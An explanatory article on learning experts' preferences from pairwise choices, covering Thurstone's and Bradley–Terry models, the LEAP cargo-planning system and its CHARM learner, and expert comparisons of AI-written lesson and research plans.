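# Learning experts' preferences from choices between displayed options, and from the reasons they give

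## Choices, preferences and the origin of paired comparison

Preference learning means working out what a person wants from their choices and putting the result in a form a machine can use. In its most common form, a person sees a series of pairs of options and says which option in each pair is better. Psychologists call this paired comparison, and they began building measuring scales from it in the 1920s. Statisticians have since applied it to chess players, wines and universities, and AI developers now use it to train language models. Much of its appeal with experts is that they can often recognise a good plan or answer without being able to write down the rule that makes it good.

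A human planner might need to send a military transport aircraft to collect cargo in Norfolk, Virginia, and deliver it to Djibouti. A scheduling program offers two plans. One takes 41 flying hours and delivers an hour late, while the other takes 43 and delivers on time. Both have the same crew type and quality of rest stops. Flying hours serve as the estimate of cost, so the choice is between a cheaper plan and a punctual one. The figures come from *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences*, a 2024 paper by Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues on LEAP, a system that learns what air-mission planners prefer.

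Suppose the planner picks the punctual plan. That choice is an event, made at a particular time between two particular options. The preference is the standing disposition behind it, and a single choice is consistent with many different preferences. A planner who would never accept a late delivery, however many extra flying hours it took to avoid one, would pick the punctual plan. So would a planner who would accept at most three extra flying hours to save an hour's delay. They make the same choice here only because the punctual plan takes two extra hours, and they would choose differently if it took five. A choice can also reflect no preference at all, if the planner misread the screen.

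Whether the punctual plan is better depends more on the plan and the world than on the planner. Perhaps nobody in Djibouti needed the cargo that day, and the extra two hours of fuel were wasted. A planner can have a settled preference, apply it without error, and still pick the worse plan. Writers in this field often treat the preferred plan as the better one. Yaman and colleagues report gains in "plan quality", but in the automated experiments they measured quality by ranking the plans according to a preference fixed in advance. Those gains are evidence that the plans fit the preference better, not that cargo moved more cheaply or arrived sooner.

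The planner can also be asked to give a reason for a choice. Yaman and colleagues give an example of a rule an expert might want to express: flying time generally matters more than lateness, but flying time doesn't matter when a plan saves less than half an hour in the air and causes more than 24 hours of delay. A rule like that covers thousands of pairs the expert has never seen, which no single choice can do. But the planner may have picked the punctual plan out of habit, or because it was at the top of the list, and then given a respectable reason afterwards.

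### Asking outright and asking by example

There are two ways to find out how the planner weighs lateness against flying hours. A direct query is a question about the weighting itself, such as how many hours of delay the planner would accept to save one hour in the air. In an indirect query, the planner sees two plans and says which is better, and someone else infers the weighting from that choice.

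The direct query is quicker whenever the expert already knows the answer. Suppose the unknown is a threshold between one and 24 hours, to the nearest hour. Each pairwise choice can at best halve the range, so finding the threshold takes up to five choices, even if the planner makes no mistakes. Yaman and colleagues ran into this problem and decided to ask for thresholds directly. In their experience, the experts already had a trade-off value in mind, and a series of pairs designed to find it would only have frustrated them.

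Many preferences are hard to state directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots to do things such as a backflip. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip in terms of joint angles, and a person cannot demonstrate one on a body with a different number of limbs. But people can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. The main advantage of an indirect query over a direct one is that the person only has to recognize the better option. The disadvantage is that inferring preferences from choices requires a model of how preferences turn into choices, and that model may be wrong.

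### Why people compare instead of scoring

An indirect query could also have the expert mark each plan out of ten instead of choosing the better one.

Marks are hard to pool because one planner's seven is another's five, and the same planner may mark more harshly after a bad week. Pooling them requires establishing that a seven means the same thing each time, and there is no obvious way to do that. Comparisons don't require a shared scale. Two planners who disagree about what deserves a seven can still both say that the punctual plan is better than the cheap one.

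The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used an example that applies here, although his purpose was different. Somebody looks at two specimens of handwriting in a slightly more generous mood than usual, so both seem a little better than they normally would. The mood would raise the marks if the person marked each specimen, but it cancels out when they compare the two. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives the algebra. If the same random quantity Y raises the impression of both options, Y appears on both sides of the inequality that decides the choice, so its size doesn't affect which option wins.

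Thurstone also described the opposite effect, contrast, which does not cancel. An unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse than it would alone, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between them. He conjectured that contrast would be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey and slight for complicated things like handwriting, but said this still needed experimental verification.

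Christiano and colleagues report that people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning what people preferred. Their raters were contractors without special expertise who watched clips one to two seconds long, so the finding may not fully apply to an expert reading two long transport plans.

A pairwise choice gives less information than a rating can. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for teaching robots from human preferences, uses the example of two recordings of a car at an intersection, one in which it speeds up and one in which it slows down. Asking which one a person prefers is a yes-or-no question, so the answer yields at most one bit. Choices often yield much less,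 and one that was 90% predictable carries under half a bit on average. A mark out of ten can in principle carry at most 3.3 bits, although a good part of that is lost when the scale is unstable.

Pairwise choices are quick to make. Contractors in the 2017 experiments averaged three to five seconds per query. Each task used several hundred to several thousand pairs and took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Experts' hours cost more and their options take longer to read, so the limit of one bit per choice matters more for them.

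### From handwriting to a formula

A single choice also doesn't show how strong the preference was. The planner gives the same answer whether they prefer the punctual plan slightly or strongly. So it is not obvious how such answers could produce a numerical scale rather than only a ranking.

Thurstone's solution was to use people's inconsistency. He noted that an observer who is shown the same pair on several occasions will not always choose the same specimen. He supposed that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression on that occasion. The closer together the two typical values are, the more often these fluctuations reverse the choice, so the proportion of choices in favour of one specimen measures the distance between the two.

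In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, the observer's impressions of all specimens fluctuate equally. The distance between two specimens is then 1.4142 times the normal deviate of the proportion (the number of standard deviations that corresponds to it on a bell curve). If an observer prefers specimen A to specimen B 76% of the time, the two are almost exactly one unit apart. The zero point is arbitrary, and the unit is the size of the observer's fluctuation.

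This method doesn't require a physical measurement. People's judgements of weight can be checked with a balance, but no instrument can check their judgements of handwriting, so the scale consists only of those judgements. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the method still provides formal checks of internal consistency. For example, if A lies one unit above B, and B one unit above C, then A should lie two units above C, which can be tested against the observer's judgements of A and C.

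Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, a deliberately severe test of the law, that it applies ideally to one observer who makes several hundred judgements of every possible pair. No working expert will make that many, so the usual solution is to pool the judgements of many people who each judge a pair once. Thurstone thought this safe enough unless the group was split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the things being compared. A panel of planners is split in this way if half care about punctuality and half about cost, and its pooled scale may not describe any of them.

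The formula in general use today has a different ancestry. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it took their names. Give each option a utility, written *u*, which is a number standing for how much the person prefers it. The chance that the person chooses option *i* over option *j* is then

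$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

When two options have equal utilities, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better-liked option a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only the difference between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility leaves the predictions unchanged, and a single utility has no meaning without another to compare it with.

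For the cargo plans, the utilities have to be calculated from features, the properties on which the options differ, which here are lateness and flying hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hour of lateness lowers a plan's utility by 2 and each flying hour lowers it by 0.5. Compared with the other plan, the punctual plan gains 2 by being an hour earlier and loses 1 by flying two hours longer. Its utility is therefore 1 higher, and the formula predicts that the planner will choose it 73% of the time.

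The formula and the two weights make up a preference model, a rule or function that predicts which option a person will prefer. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best match the recorded choices. A preference model need not contain utilities. Yaman and colleagues began with lexicographic preferences, in which a person compares options on the most important feature and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Such a model predicts that a planner who puts lateness first will always choose the more punctual plan, whether it takes two extra flying hours or two hundred.

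The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in a third way in 1959. He started from a condition on the choices themselves rather than from assumptions about fluctuating impressions. Under this condition, now known as Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. For example, a planner might choose among four plans with chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If the last two plans are removed, the odds between the first two stay at four to three, so their chances become 57% and 43%. Applied to pairs, the axiom gives the Bradley–Terry model.

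Thurstone's theory and Luce's axiom make nearly the same predictions for choices between two options, although the two look unrelated. Yellott recounts that Luce published a table showing the predictions to be virtually identical, and Hamilton and colleagues say that models fitted in the two ways usually come out very similar. Pairwise choices are therefore poor evidence of which account of the mind is right, but for somebody who only wants to predict the next pairwise choice, it matters little which one they use.

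### How the method came to train AI systems

Christiano and colleagues brought paired comparison to large neural networks in 2017. They were working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Somebody must first specify what earns the reward, and they used people's choices to do this. A contractor watched two short clips of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network gave each clip a score, and training adjusted the network until the differences in score predicted the picks by the Bradley–Terry formula, with an allowance for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. The program then trained with the scores as its reward, while contractors compared new clips. Such a network is called a reward model, which is a preference model whose scores are used to train an AI system or rank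 its outputs. Human feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions was enough to solve complex tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot locomotion, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip. Developers of language models later applied the same formula to written answers, and it is still in use. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a ratio of the same form to whole recorded behaviours. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists aligning AI systems with human preferences among the standard applications of paired comparison, along with ranking sports teams. In all these uses, as with handwriting, a high score predicts that people like those who supplied the choices would pick the option after looking at it for about as long as they did.

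## Running the experiment: two automated options and one expert

The experiment needs a program that can produce more than one acceptable option for the same task, and an expert who will choose between them. The experimenter has to set up the choice carefully so that only the expert's preference explains the answer.

In LEAP, an expert chose between cargo plans. In two more recent studies, human experts compared text written by language models. For *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 experts on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, to compare lesson plans that language models had written for particular students. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had 25 people who work in machine learning, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compare the research plans a language model wrote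 before and after extra training.

### Producing the pair

Both options have to answer the same request. Otherwise an expert might prefer a lesson plan because it was for a student who was easier to teach. Each pair of lesson plans in StudentBench started from one student's marked pre-test, and each pair of research plans started from one research goal.

LEAP's options came from the Global Mission Scheduler, an existing program that picks an aircraft's stops and works out its timetable. For the mission from Norfolk to Djibouti, the program produced four plans with different stops for fuel and crew rest. Yaman and colleagues described each plan by four features.

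| Plan | Lateness (hours) | Crew type | Rest quality | Flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | augmented | reasonable | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | augmented | preferred | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | augmented | reasonable | 43 |
| 4 | 4 | basic | undesirable | 44 |

Lateness is the number of hours past the deadline, and is zero for a delivery that arrives on time or early. An augmented crew has extra members, which allows longer flights without a stop. Rest quality is a rating of the places where the crew sleeps.

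Plans 1 and 3 are the cheap and punctual plans from the earlier example. They differ on only two features, and each is better on one, so the planner's choice shows which feature matters more to them for differences of that size. If one plan were both earlier and cheaper, nearly every planner would pick it, and the choice would reveal almost nothing about their priorities.

A scheduler's ordinary output may not contain useful pairs. In *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023) built a software-agent scheduler that learns from pairwise choices, and tested it on simulated users. For a user who cared about how quickly the agent reached each goal, collecting 100 choices before each update gave clearly worse schedules than collecting five or 25. The likely reason is that the initial scheduler did not take time into account. The first 100 pairs therefore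 contained few fast schedules, and the model learned to tell slow schedules from slower ones but could not reliably compare fast ones. With smaller batches, the scheduler improved early and then produced better options to compare.

The experimenter should also remove differences between the options that don't matter. Goel and colleagues trained their model with a checklist for each research goal. In early trials the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan satisfies more of a checklist, so they penalised any plan over 750 words. Without the limit, the experts might have been choosing between a short plan and a very long one.

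### What the expert sees and what to ask

Next the experimenter decides which features to record and display. Dann and colleagues claim that their method can learn any preference, provided the recorded features cover everything the user cares about, which is a demanding condition. For example, a planner might reject a plan because it stops at an airfield where crews have had trouble. If the airfield isn't among the recorded features, the model will attribute the choice to lateness or flying hours, whichever favoured the chosen plan.

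Recording every conceivable feature makes the screen slower to read and gives the model more possibilities to tell apart. If a planner ranks features strictly by importance, four features can be ordered in 24 ways and eight in 40,320.

The question experts are asked can decide which option wins. Goel and colleagues asked their experts six questions about each pair of plans. For the overall question, experts scored each plan out of ten on how useful it would be to an average machine learning graduate student who had to carry it out. The trained model's plan won 70.0% of these judgements, give or take 5.3 points. It also won 77.1% on meeting the requirements of the goal, 73.4% on expected results, and 72.5% on soundness. But it won only 43.7% on making clear what to do, and 36.4% on being feasible without unnecessary complexity, so an experimenter who had asked only about feasibility would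 have concluded that training made the plans worse.

If experts are asked only "which is better?", each must decide how much complexity to accept for more thoroughness. They at least judge for the same purpose if the question states the use, as in "which of these would you send today?"

The marks were close, averaging 7.89 for the trained model's plans and 7.31 for the original model's. Three experts judged each of the 100 goals, with 45 minutes set aside for each judgement, or 225 hours in all. They were unanimous on only 33 goals, and the trained model won 31 of those. Three judges who each independently favoured the trained model 70% of the time, whatever the goal, would produce a similar result, agreeing on about 37 goals in 100 and splitting them 34 to 3. The study is good evidence that experts tend to prefer the trained model's plans, but weak evidence that they agree about which particular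 plans are better. Equal marks may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the answers about expected results are forecasts.

### Sides, sources, ties and repeats

People have habits about where they look and click. Suppose an expert has no preference between two programs but picks the left-hand plan 60% of the time. If one program's plans always appear on the left, that program wins 60% of the choices. If the experimenter puts the plans on random sides, it wins about 50%, and the habit adds noise without favouring either program. Northcutt and colleagues labelled their lesson plans A and B and randomised the order separately for each reviewer. Dann and colleagues built their model so that swapping the two options always swaps their predicted chances of being chosen. This stops the model from learning a preference for one side, but if one program's plans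 always appeared on the side experts favour, the model would learn a preference for that program.

Experts may also have opinions about who made the options. A planner who has used one scheduler for ten years may trust its plans or be tired of them. Hiding the source guards against both, and StudentBench withheld the models' names. But when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models' conversations with students for six teaching habits, such as asking for an explanation, the models fell into groups by company with no overlap. If written plans differ in similar ways, a reviewer who knows the models well might sometimes guess the source.

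Whether to allow ties depends on what the experimenter would do with them. Forcing a choice turns real ties into random choices that look like preferences in the data, but if ties are allowed, some experts will use them to avoid hard decisions. Dann and colleagues accepted "equal" as an answer and trained their model to predict even chances for that pair, so the answer still carried information. Northcutt and colleagues dropped ties when they fitted their preference model, which discarded the evidence that the two plans were close. This affected some of the eight questions reviewers answered about each pair more than others. Reviewers called a tie in about 4% of reviews when asked how well the plan divided up the student's time, and in about 18% when asked whether the difficulty was right.

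StudentBench also recorded reviewers' degree of preference on a five-level scale. A strong preference counted twice as much as a slight one in the fitted scores. Degrees keep some of the information that a bare choice loses, but one reviewer's "strong" may be another's "slight", which is a problem that comparison was meant to avoid. The double weighting also gives more influence to reviewers who often report strong preferences.

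Repeating some pairs measures how consistent the expert is. If an expert gives the wrong answer to a pair with probability *e*, independently each time, then two answers to the same pair disagree with probability

$$2e(1-e)$$

An expert who makes errors on 10% of choices will disagree with themselves on 18% of repeats, so the experimenter can estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate. Swapping the sides on the second showing helps, because an expert who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves. An expert who gives the same answer both times may still be wrong.

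An attention check is a pair with an obvious answer, such as two plans that are identical except that one is a day late. It catches people who click without reading. With experts, though, a failed check may mean that the experimenter was wrong about the answer, so it is worth asking the expert before throwing away the session.

Northcutt and colleagues screened their students for rushing answers and switching tabs, but they don't report giving reviewers attention checks or showing any reviewer the same pair twice. The 2,028 reviews covered 852 pairs, with one to five reviewers per pair, so they can show where reviewers disagreed, but not whether a disagreement came from a difference in taste or a mistake.

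### How LEAP learns from the choices

LEAP queried its expert both directly and indirectly, choosing questions to reduce its uncertainty about the planner's preference. It asked directly for thresholds in its trade-off trees, the rules for exceptions that it built when the expert reordered a ranked list of plans.

Direct queries work badly when people answer before seeing the consequences. Williams, Bailey and colleagues, in *Interactive Preferences and Decision-Theoretic Planning*, give the example of an imaginary student, Petra, who sincerely tells a course-planning program that she badly wants to take artificial intelligence and wants to avoid programming languages. The program plans for artificial intelligence, but when she sees that she has a poor chance of a good grade in it, she reverses her preferences.

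The answers to LEAP's indirect queries go to a learning algorithm called CHARM, which assumes that the planner's preference is lexicographic and looks for the order of importance among the features. *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) describes the voting method behind it. Every feature starts at rank 1, the most important. For each recorded choice, the program finds the features on which the two plans differ and keeps only those with the best rank. Each of these votes for the plan that is better on that feature. If the plan the expert chose gets more votes, the ranks stay as they are. If it gets fewer, every feature that voted for the other plan drops one rank. The 2008 method does the same after a tie. The program goes through the choices repeatedly until the ranks stop changing.

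CHARM must be told in advance which direction is better on each feature. Less lateness, better rest and fewer flying hours are clearly preferable. The better crew type is unclear because Yaman and colleagues contradict themselves about it. In one passage, a planner who puts crew type first picks plan 4, the only plan with a basic crew. A few lines later, a planner chooses plan 3, and LEAP responds by requesting an augmented crew from the scheduler. This section assumes for now that a basic crew is better.

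Suppose the expert picks plan 3 as the best of the four. That implies three comparisons, each of which plan 3 wins.

| Comparison | Votes for plan 3 | Votes against | Feature that drops to rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | lateness | flying hours | flying hours |
| 3 against 2 | lateness | rest quality | rest quality |
| 3 against 4 | lateness | crew type | crew type |

In the first comparison, crew type and rest quality are the same for both plans, so only lateness and flying hours vote. They tie, and CHARM lowers the rank of flying hours. In the second, flying hours again favour the rejected plan, but they don't vote because they now rank below lateness and rest quality. In the third, only lateness and crew type vote. On the second pass, lateness is alone at rank 1 and predicts all three choices correctly, so CHARM stops. It has put lateness first and left the other three features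 at the same rank, so six of the 24 possible orders remain.

All four plans differ in lateness, so a planner who puts lateness first will rank them 3, 1, 2, 4 whatever they put second. The remaining comparisons in this table therefore wouldn't show what comes second. To find that out, the program has to produce two plans that are equally late.

Now assume that an augmented crew is better. Crew type then favors plan 3 over plan 4 and never drops in rank, so it stays tied with lateness at rank 1. Eight orders remain, including two that put crew type first. The LEAP paper likewise concludes that lateness and crew type are the two most important features. The expert made the same choice in both cases, and only the experimenter's assumption about crews changed.

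The rule for ties also matters. If a tied vote left the ranks unchanged and a basic crew were better, crew type would keep the same rank as lateness, and the model would still rate plans 3 and 4 as equal after the expert had chosen between them.

CHARM learns quickly from a planner who follows a strict order and makes no mistakes. The 2008 paper by Yaman and colleagues shows that no feature that matters to the planner ever drops below its true rank. If all four features matter, they can drop at most six ranks in total (none for the most important, then one, two and three). Each mistaken or tied prediction moves at least one of them down a rank, so CHARM can make at most six such predictions.

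But the guarantee fails if the planner makes a mistake, and Yaman and colleagues assumed for LEAP that the expert's choices were free of error. After the three comparisons above, with a basic crew as the better one, the planner might see plans 3 and 4 again and click on plan 4 by accident. No order can fit both answers. Under the 2008 rules, lateness drops, then the other features drop again, and so on until all four are at rank 4, the lowest rank. The features are then level, as they were at the start, so one wrong click has erased everything the model had learned.

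A slip is harder to detect on a pair that appears only once. If the planner mistakenly clicks on plan 2 when comparing it with plan 3, and answers the other two comparisons correctly, the three answers are consistent with those of somebody who puts rest quality first. CHARM would learn that order, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake, which is the practical reason for repeating pairs.

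Other learners tolerate mistakes better. Dann and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for some choices that go against the stronger preference, and reversed some of their simulated user's answers at random. The schedules were almost as good until about 10 to 15% of the answers were wrong. With 25% wrong, they were worse but still better than those of a program that ignored preferences. However, the method needed more questions, about 80 comparisons to learn a simple weighting of goals and about 250 when the weighting changed with circumstances.

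### Steering the scheduler without changing its code

Once LEAP has an order of importance, it has to make the scheduler produce plans that fit it. Organisations are often reluctant to alter planning software they have already certified, and modifying it can be expensive. So Yaman and colleagues changed only the scheduler's inputs and settings, an approach they call nudging.

The scheduler first chooses the stops that minimise total time on the route, including a time penalty for rest stops at less favoured bases. It then works out when the aircraft can land and take off. LEAP nudges the scheduler differently for each of the four features. For lateness, it requires the aircraft to land by the due date, and extends that deadline six hours at a time if no plan meets it. For crew type, it requests the preferred crew and switches to the other if that fails. To favour good rest stops, it reduces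 the time penalty at the best bases. To favour short flights, it sets the penalty at every base to zero, so that the total depends mainly on flying time.

The last two nudges change the same setting in incompatible ways, so LEAP can combine at most three of the four. It applies whichever of the two matters more to the planner. The designers could work out the nudges and their conflicts because they knew the scheduler well. They suggest using machine learning to find the nudges in a program whose workings nobody can inspect.

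The published tests are automated. For each mission, the researchers took an order of importance for the four features, ran the scheduler with and without nudges, and kept up to ten of the best plans from each run. They then ranked all the plans together by that order. They tried every order on five missions, nudging only the most important feature.

Two of the five missions allowed so little flexibility that nudging did not change the plans, except when flying time was the top priority. On the other three, LEAP's best plan always ranked first, and its plans never ranked below the ordinary ones. LEAP's advantage was greatest when flying time was the top priority. When rest quality was the top priority, the ordinary scheduler often tied for first because it already favoured good rest stops.

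These results show that the nudges work, but they don't test CHARM, because the researchers gave LEAP the preference and no expert had to answer any questions. The researchers report that experts also evaluated the plans in person, but they omit those results for lack of space.

A further test combined several nudges on a single mission, which the researchers picked because it allowed many different plans. Combining nudges improved the plans for most priority orders, but not when flying time came first. In the flying-time-first order they examined, lateness came second, so a strict ranking could place a plan that saved five minutes in the air above one that arrived days earlier. The nudges had produced more balanced plans, which a real planner would normally have preferred, but the strict ranking placed them lower. When the researchers re-ranked the plans with a trade-off tree from a session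 with their expert, the balanced plans rose to the top.

Dann and colleagues did publish a test with people, but it used a video game and no experts. Ten adults with a background in computer science oversaw an automated player in a simplified version of *Super Mario World*. For each pair of attempts, they saw the goals reached, the time taken, the coins collected and the enemies defeated. They compared ten pairs, the scheduler adapted, and they compared ten more. The 20 comparisons took less than five minutes. Shown average results, all ten preferred the attempts produced after the first round to the original ones, seven strongly. The second round brought no noticeable improvement. The researchers attributed the fast learning to the participants' simple preferences, which often put finishing the level first. Air-mission planners may be harder to satisfy, but unlike LEAP's published tests,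 this experiment had the same people make the choices that steered the scheduler and judge the result.

### Reviewers' preferences and students' gains

StudentBench lets us check experts' choices against students' test scores. In a separate part of the study, students took a GRE test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test. Their learning gain is the rise in the percentage of questions they answered correctly from the first test to the second. If the reviewers could recognise good teaching from a lesson plan, students should have learned more from the AI tutors whose plans the reviewers preferred.

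Northcutt and colleagues don't report a test of whether the preferred tutors taught better, and their data could hardly settle it. The reviewers' judgments showed clear differences between most pairs of tutors, but the students' gains did not. Adjusted for starting scores, average gains for the 12 AI tutors in the combined comparison ran from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points. Differences that large would turn up about three times in four if all 12 taught equally well. The tests could detect an effect of teaching, since students with AI tutors gained about six points more than those who watched videos. But each tutor had only 150 to 180 sessions, which left most averages uncertain by more than two points either way, so a modest advantage for the preferred tutors could have gone unnoticed.

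The results for Anthropic's Opus models show how limited the evidence is. The models did well with the reviewers on lesson planning and practice problems, but their average gains differed widely. Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting had the largest of the 12 tutors, and the newer Opus 5 ranked tenth.

The lesson plan was also only one part of each session. Most of the hour went to conversation and practice, which the reviewers never saw. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies helped some tutors whose plans the reviewers disliked. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, which were associated with more correct practice, which in turn was associated with larger gains. But across the 12 tutors, reply time had essentially no correlation with learning gain, and the slowest tutor had the second-largest gain. A cleaner test would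 have the same tutor teach some students from the preferred plan and others from the rejected one.

The reviewers' judgements did agree with one measure of student behaviour, which was how often students pressed a button to dispute the marking of a practice answer. In mathematics, the tutors whose practice problems the reviewers preferred drew fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.90 when the reviewers judged only whether the examples were accurate. In the verbal sessions, where disputes were rare, the correlations were weaker and could easily have been chance. Students may be mistaken when they dispute a marking, but these students had not seen the reviewers' choices.

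## Fitting a preference model to the choices and picking the next pair

After an expert has chosen an option from each pair in a batch, the experimenter fits a preference model to the choices. CHARM does this with votes, and a single wrong click can erase what it has learned. The more common method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. With this method, a wrong click shifts the utilities somewhat, but the rest of the data still counts.

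### One utility per option

Suppose a planner compares plans A and B ten times and picks A eight times. If the chance of picking A is *p*, these ten choices have probability *p*⁸(1 − *p*)². This probability is about 0.001 when *p* is 50% and reaches its maximum, about 0.007, when *p* is 80%. So the maximum-likelihood estimate of *p* is 80%, the share of comparisons in which the planner picked A.

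In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two options' utilities is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first over the second. If the planner picks A over B in 8 of 10 choices, the odds are 4 to 1, and A's utility is 1.39 higher than B's. If the planner also picks B over C in 6 of 10 choices, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and B's utility is 0.41 higher than C's. Multiplying the odds gives 6 to 1 for A over C, a utility difference of 1.79. The model therefore predicts a 6/7, or 86%, chance that the planner would choose A over C, although the planner has never compared them.

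With more options and more pairs, a computer has to estimate all the utilities together. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give the condition that the estimates satisfy. For every option *r*,

$$w_r = \sum_j m_{rj}\, p_{rj}$$

Here *w* is the number of times the expert chose option *r*, *m* is the number of times *r* appeared against option *j*, and *p* is the model's probability that *r* wins. In words, each option's actual wins must equal the wins the model predicts for it. The computer raises the utility of any option that has won more often than predicted, and repeats the adjustment until actual and predicted wins match for every option. Given which pairs the expert saw, the fit depends only on each option's total number of wins, not on which opponents it beat.

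The equation has no finite solution for an option that has won or lost every time. If A beats B in ten choices out of ten, raising A's utility always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. This happens often when each option appears only a few times. In one exercise with 150 exam essays, each judged about 13 times, eight essays won or lost all their comparisons.

Statisticians deal with this by adding a penalty that pulls extreme estimates back. One popular penalty treats ten wins out of ten as 9.7 wins and no wins as 0.3. The model then predicts that A beats B 97% of the time, which puts A 3.5 above B. The choices show only that A is well ahead, and the penalty determines the size of the gap.

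### Weights instead of separate utilities

A separate utility for each plan tells the experimenter nothing about the plan the scheduler will produce tomorrow. So most systems calculate utility as a weighted sum of features, as in the earlier cargo example:

$$u(x) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x)$$

Each *f* is a feature of option *x*, and each *w* is the weight on it. The cargo plans have four features, so the model needs four weights no matter how many plans there are.

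Suppose the planner sees many pairs of equally late plans, where one plan takes two hours longer in the air, and picks the shorter flight 73% of the time. A 73% chance corresponds to a utility difference of 1, so each flying hour lowers utility by 0.5. In other pairs, one plan arrives an hour earlier but takes two hours longer in the air, and the planner picks the earlier one 73% of the time. The earlier plan loses 1 for its extra flying, yet its utility is still 1 higher, so an hour of lateness must lower utility by 2. Real choices rarely fall into such tidy groups, so the computer looks for the weights that fit all of them at once.

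Some systems adjust the weights after every choice instead of refitting everything. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, used this approach for software that explains how to solve a Sudoku. The same digit can have many explanations. In their example, one explanation cites eight filled cells and one rule about a block of the grid, and another cites four cells and three rules. The second is shorter, but they consider the first easier to follow. Their features count the cells and rules of each kind, and the weights are costs, so a lower total is better. After each choice, the weights change by

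$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\big(f(\text{rejected}) - f(\text{chosen})\big)$$

where η sets the size of the step. If the chosen explanation used fewer row rules than the rejected one, row rules become more costly.

A maximum-likelihood step under the Bradley–Terry model moves the weights in the same direction, but multiplies the change by the probability the model had given to the rejected option, so expected choices move the weights much less than surprising ones. Foschini and colleagues' rule takes the full step in both cases. It is also sensitive to scale, because a feature with values in the dozens moves its weight much further than one that is always 0, 1 or 2. They got the best average results by dividing each feature by the larger of its two values in the current pair.

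In a weighted sum, an extra hour of delay counts as much on a plan that is already 20 hours late as on one that is due on time. A weighted sum also can't express exceptions like those in LEAP's trade-off trees, so the experimenter has to add a feature for each exception or use another kind of model.

### When no scale fits

Suppose the planner later compares A with C and picks A five times out of ten. The model had predicted 86%. No set of utilities can reproduce 80%, 60% and 50% together, because the first two figures determine the third.

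These counts don't imply that the planner was careless, because ten perfectly consistent planners who each judge every pair once could produce them. This happens if four rank the plans A > B > C, three rank them C > A > B, two rank them B > C > A, and one ranks them A > C > B. Still, no Bradley–Terry scale can reproduce the panel's combined counts.

Ten choices per pair are too few to be sure that a single scale is wrong. If it were right, a mismatch this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight. With 100 choices per pair in the same proportions, the mismatch would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

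Maximum likelihood produces utilities whether or not the expert's choices come from utilities. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain what the fitted utilities mean without assuming that utilities lie behind the choice probabilities. They prove that, with enough data, fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. The fit averages this divergence over the pairs, weighting each pair by how often the expert saw it.

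That last condition can change the result. The table gives the fitted probabilities for plans A, B and C when the planner sees every pair equally often, and when they see the pair B and C ten times as often as either other pair.

| Choice | Planner's actual rate | Fit with equal showings | Fit with B and C shown ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 67% | 61% |
| B over C | 60% | 47% | 58% |
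| A over C | 50% | 63% | 69% |

If the experimenter shows every pair equally often, the model ranks the options by total wins. It therefore ranks C, with nine wins, above B, with eight, although the planner prefers B to C when the two appear together. If the experimenter shows B and C together more often, the model ranks B above C, even though the planner's preferences are the same.

More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices for which the same Bradley–Terry model was the closest fit, though it fit only the first set exactly. With 128 choices, the predicted probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average for the first set and 10 for the second. With 131,072 choices, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6 points. By then the fitted utilities were close to that model's in both cases, but the model's probabilities were wrong for the second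 set.

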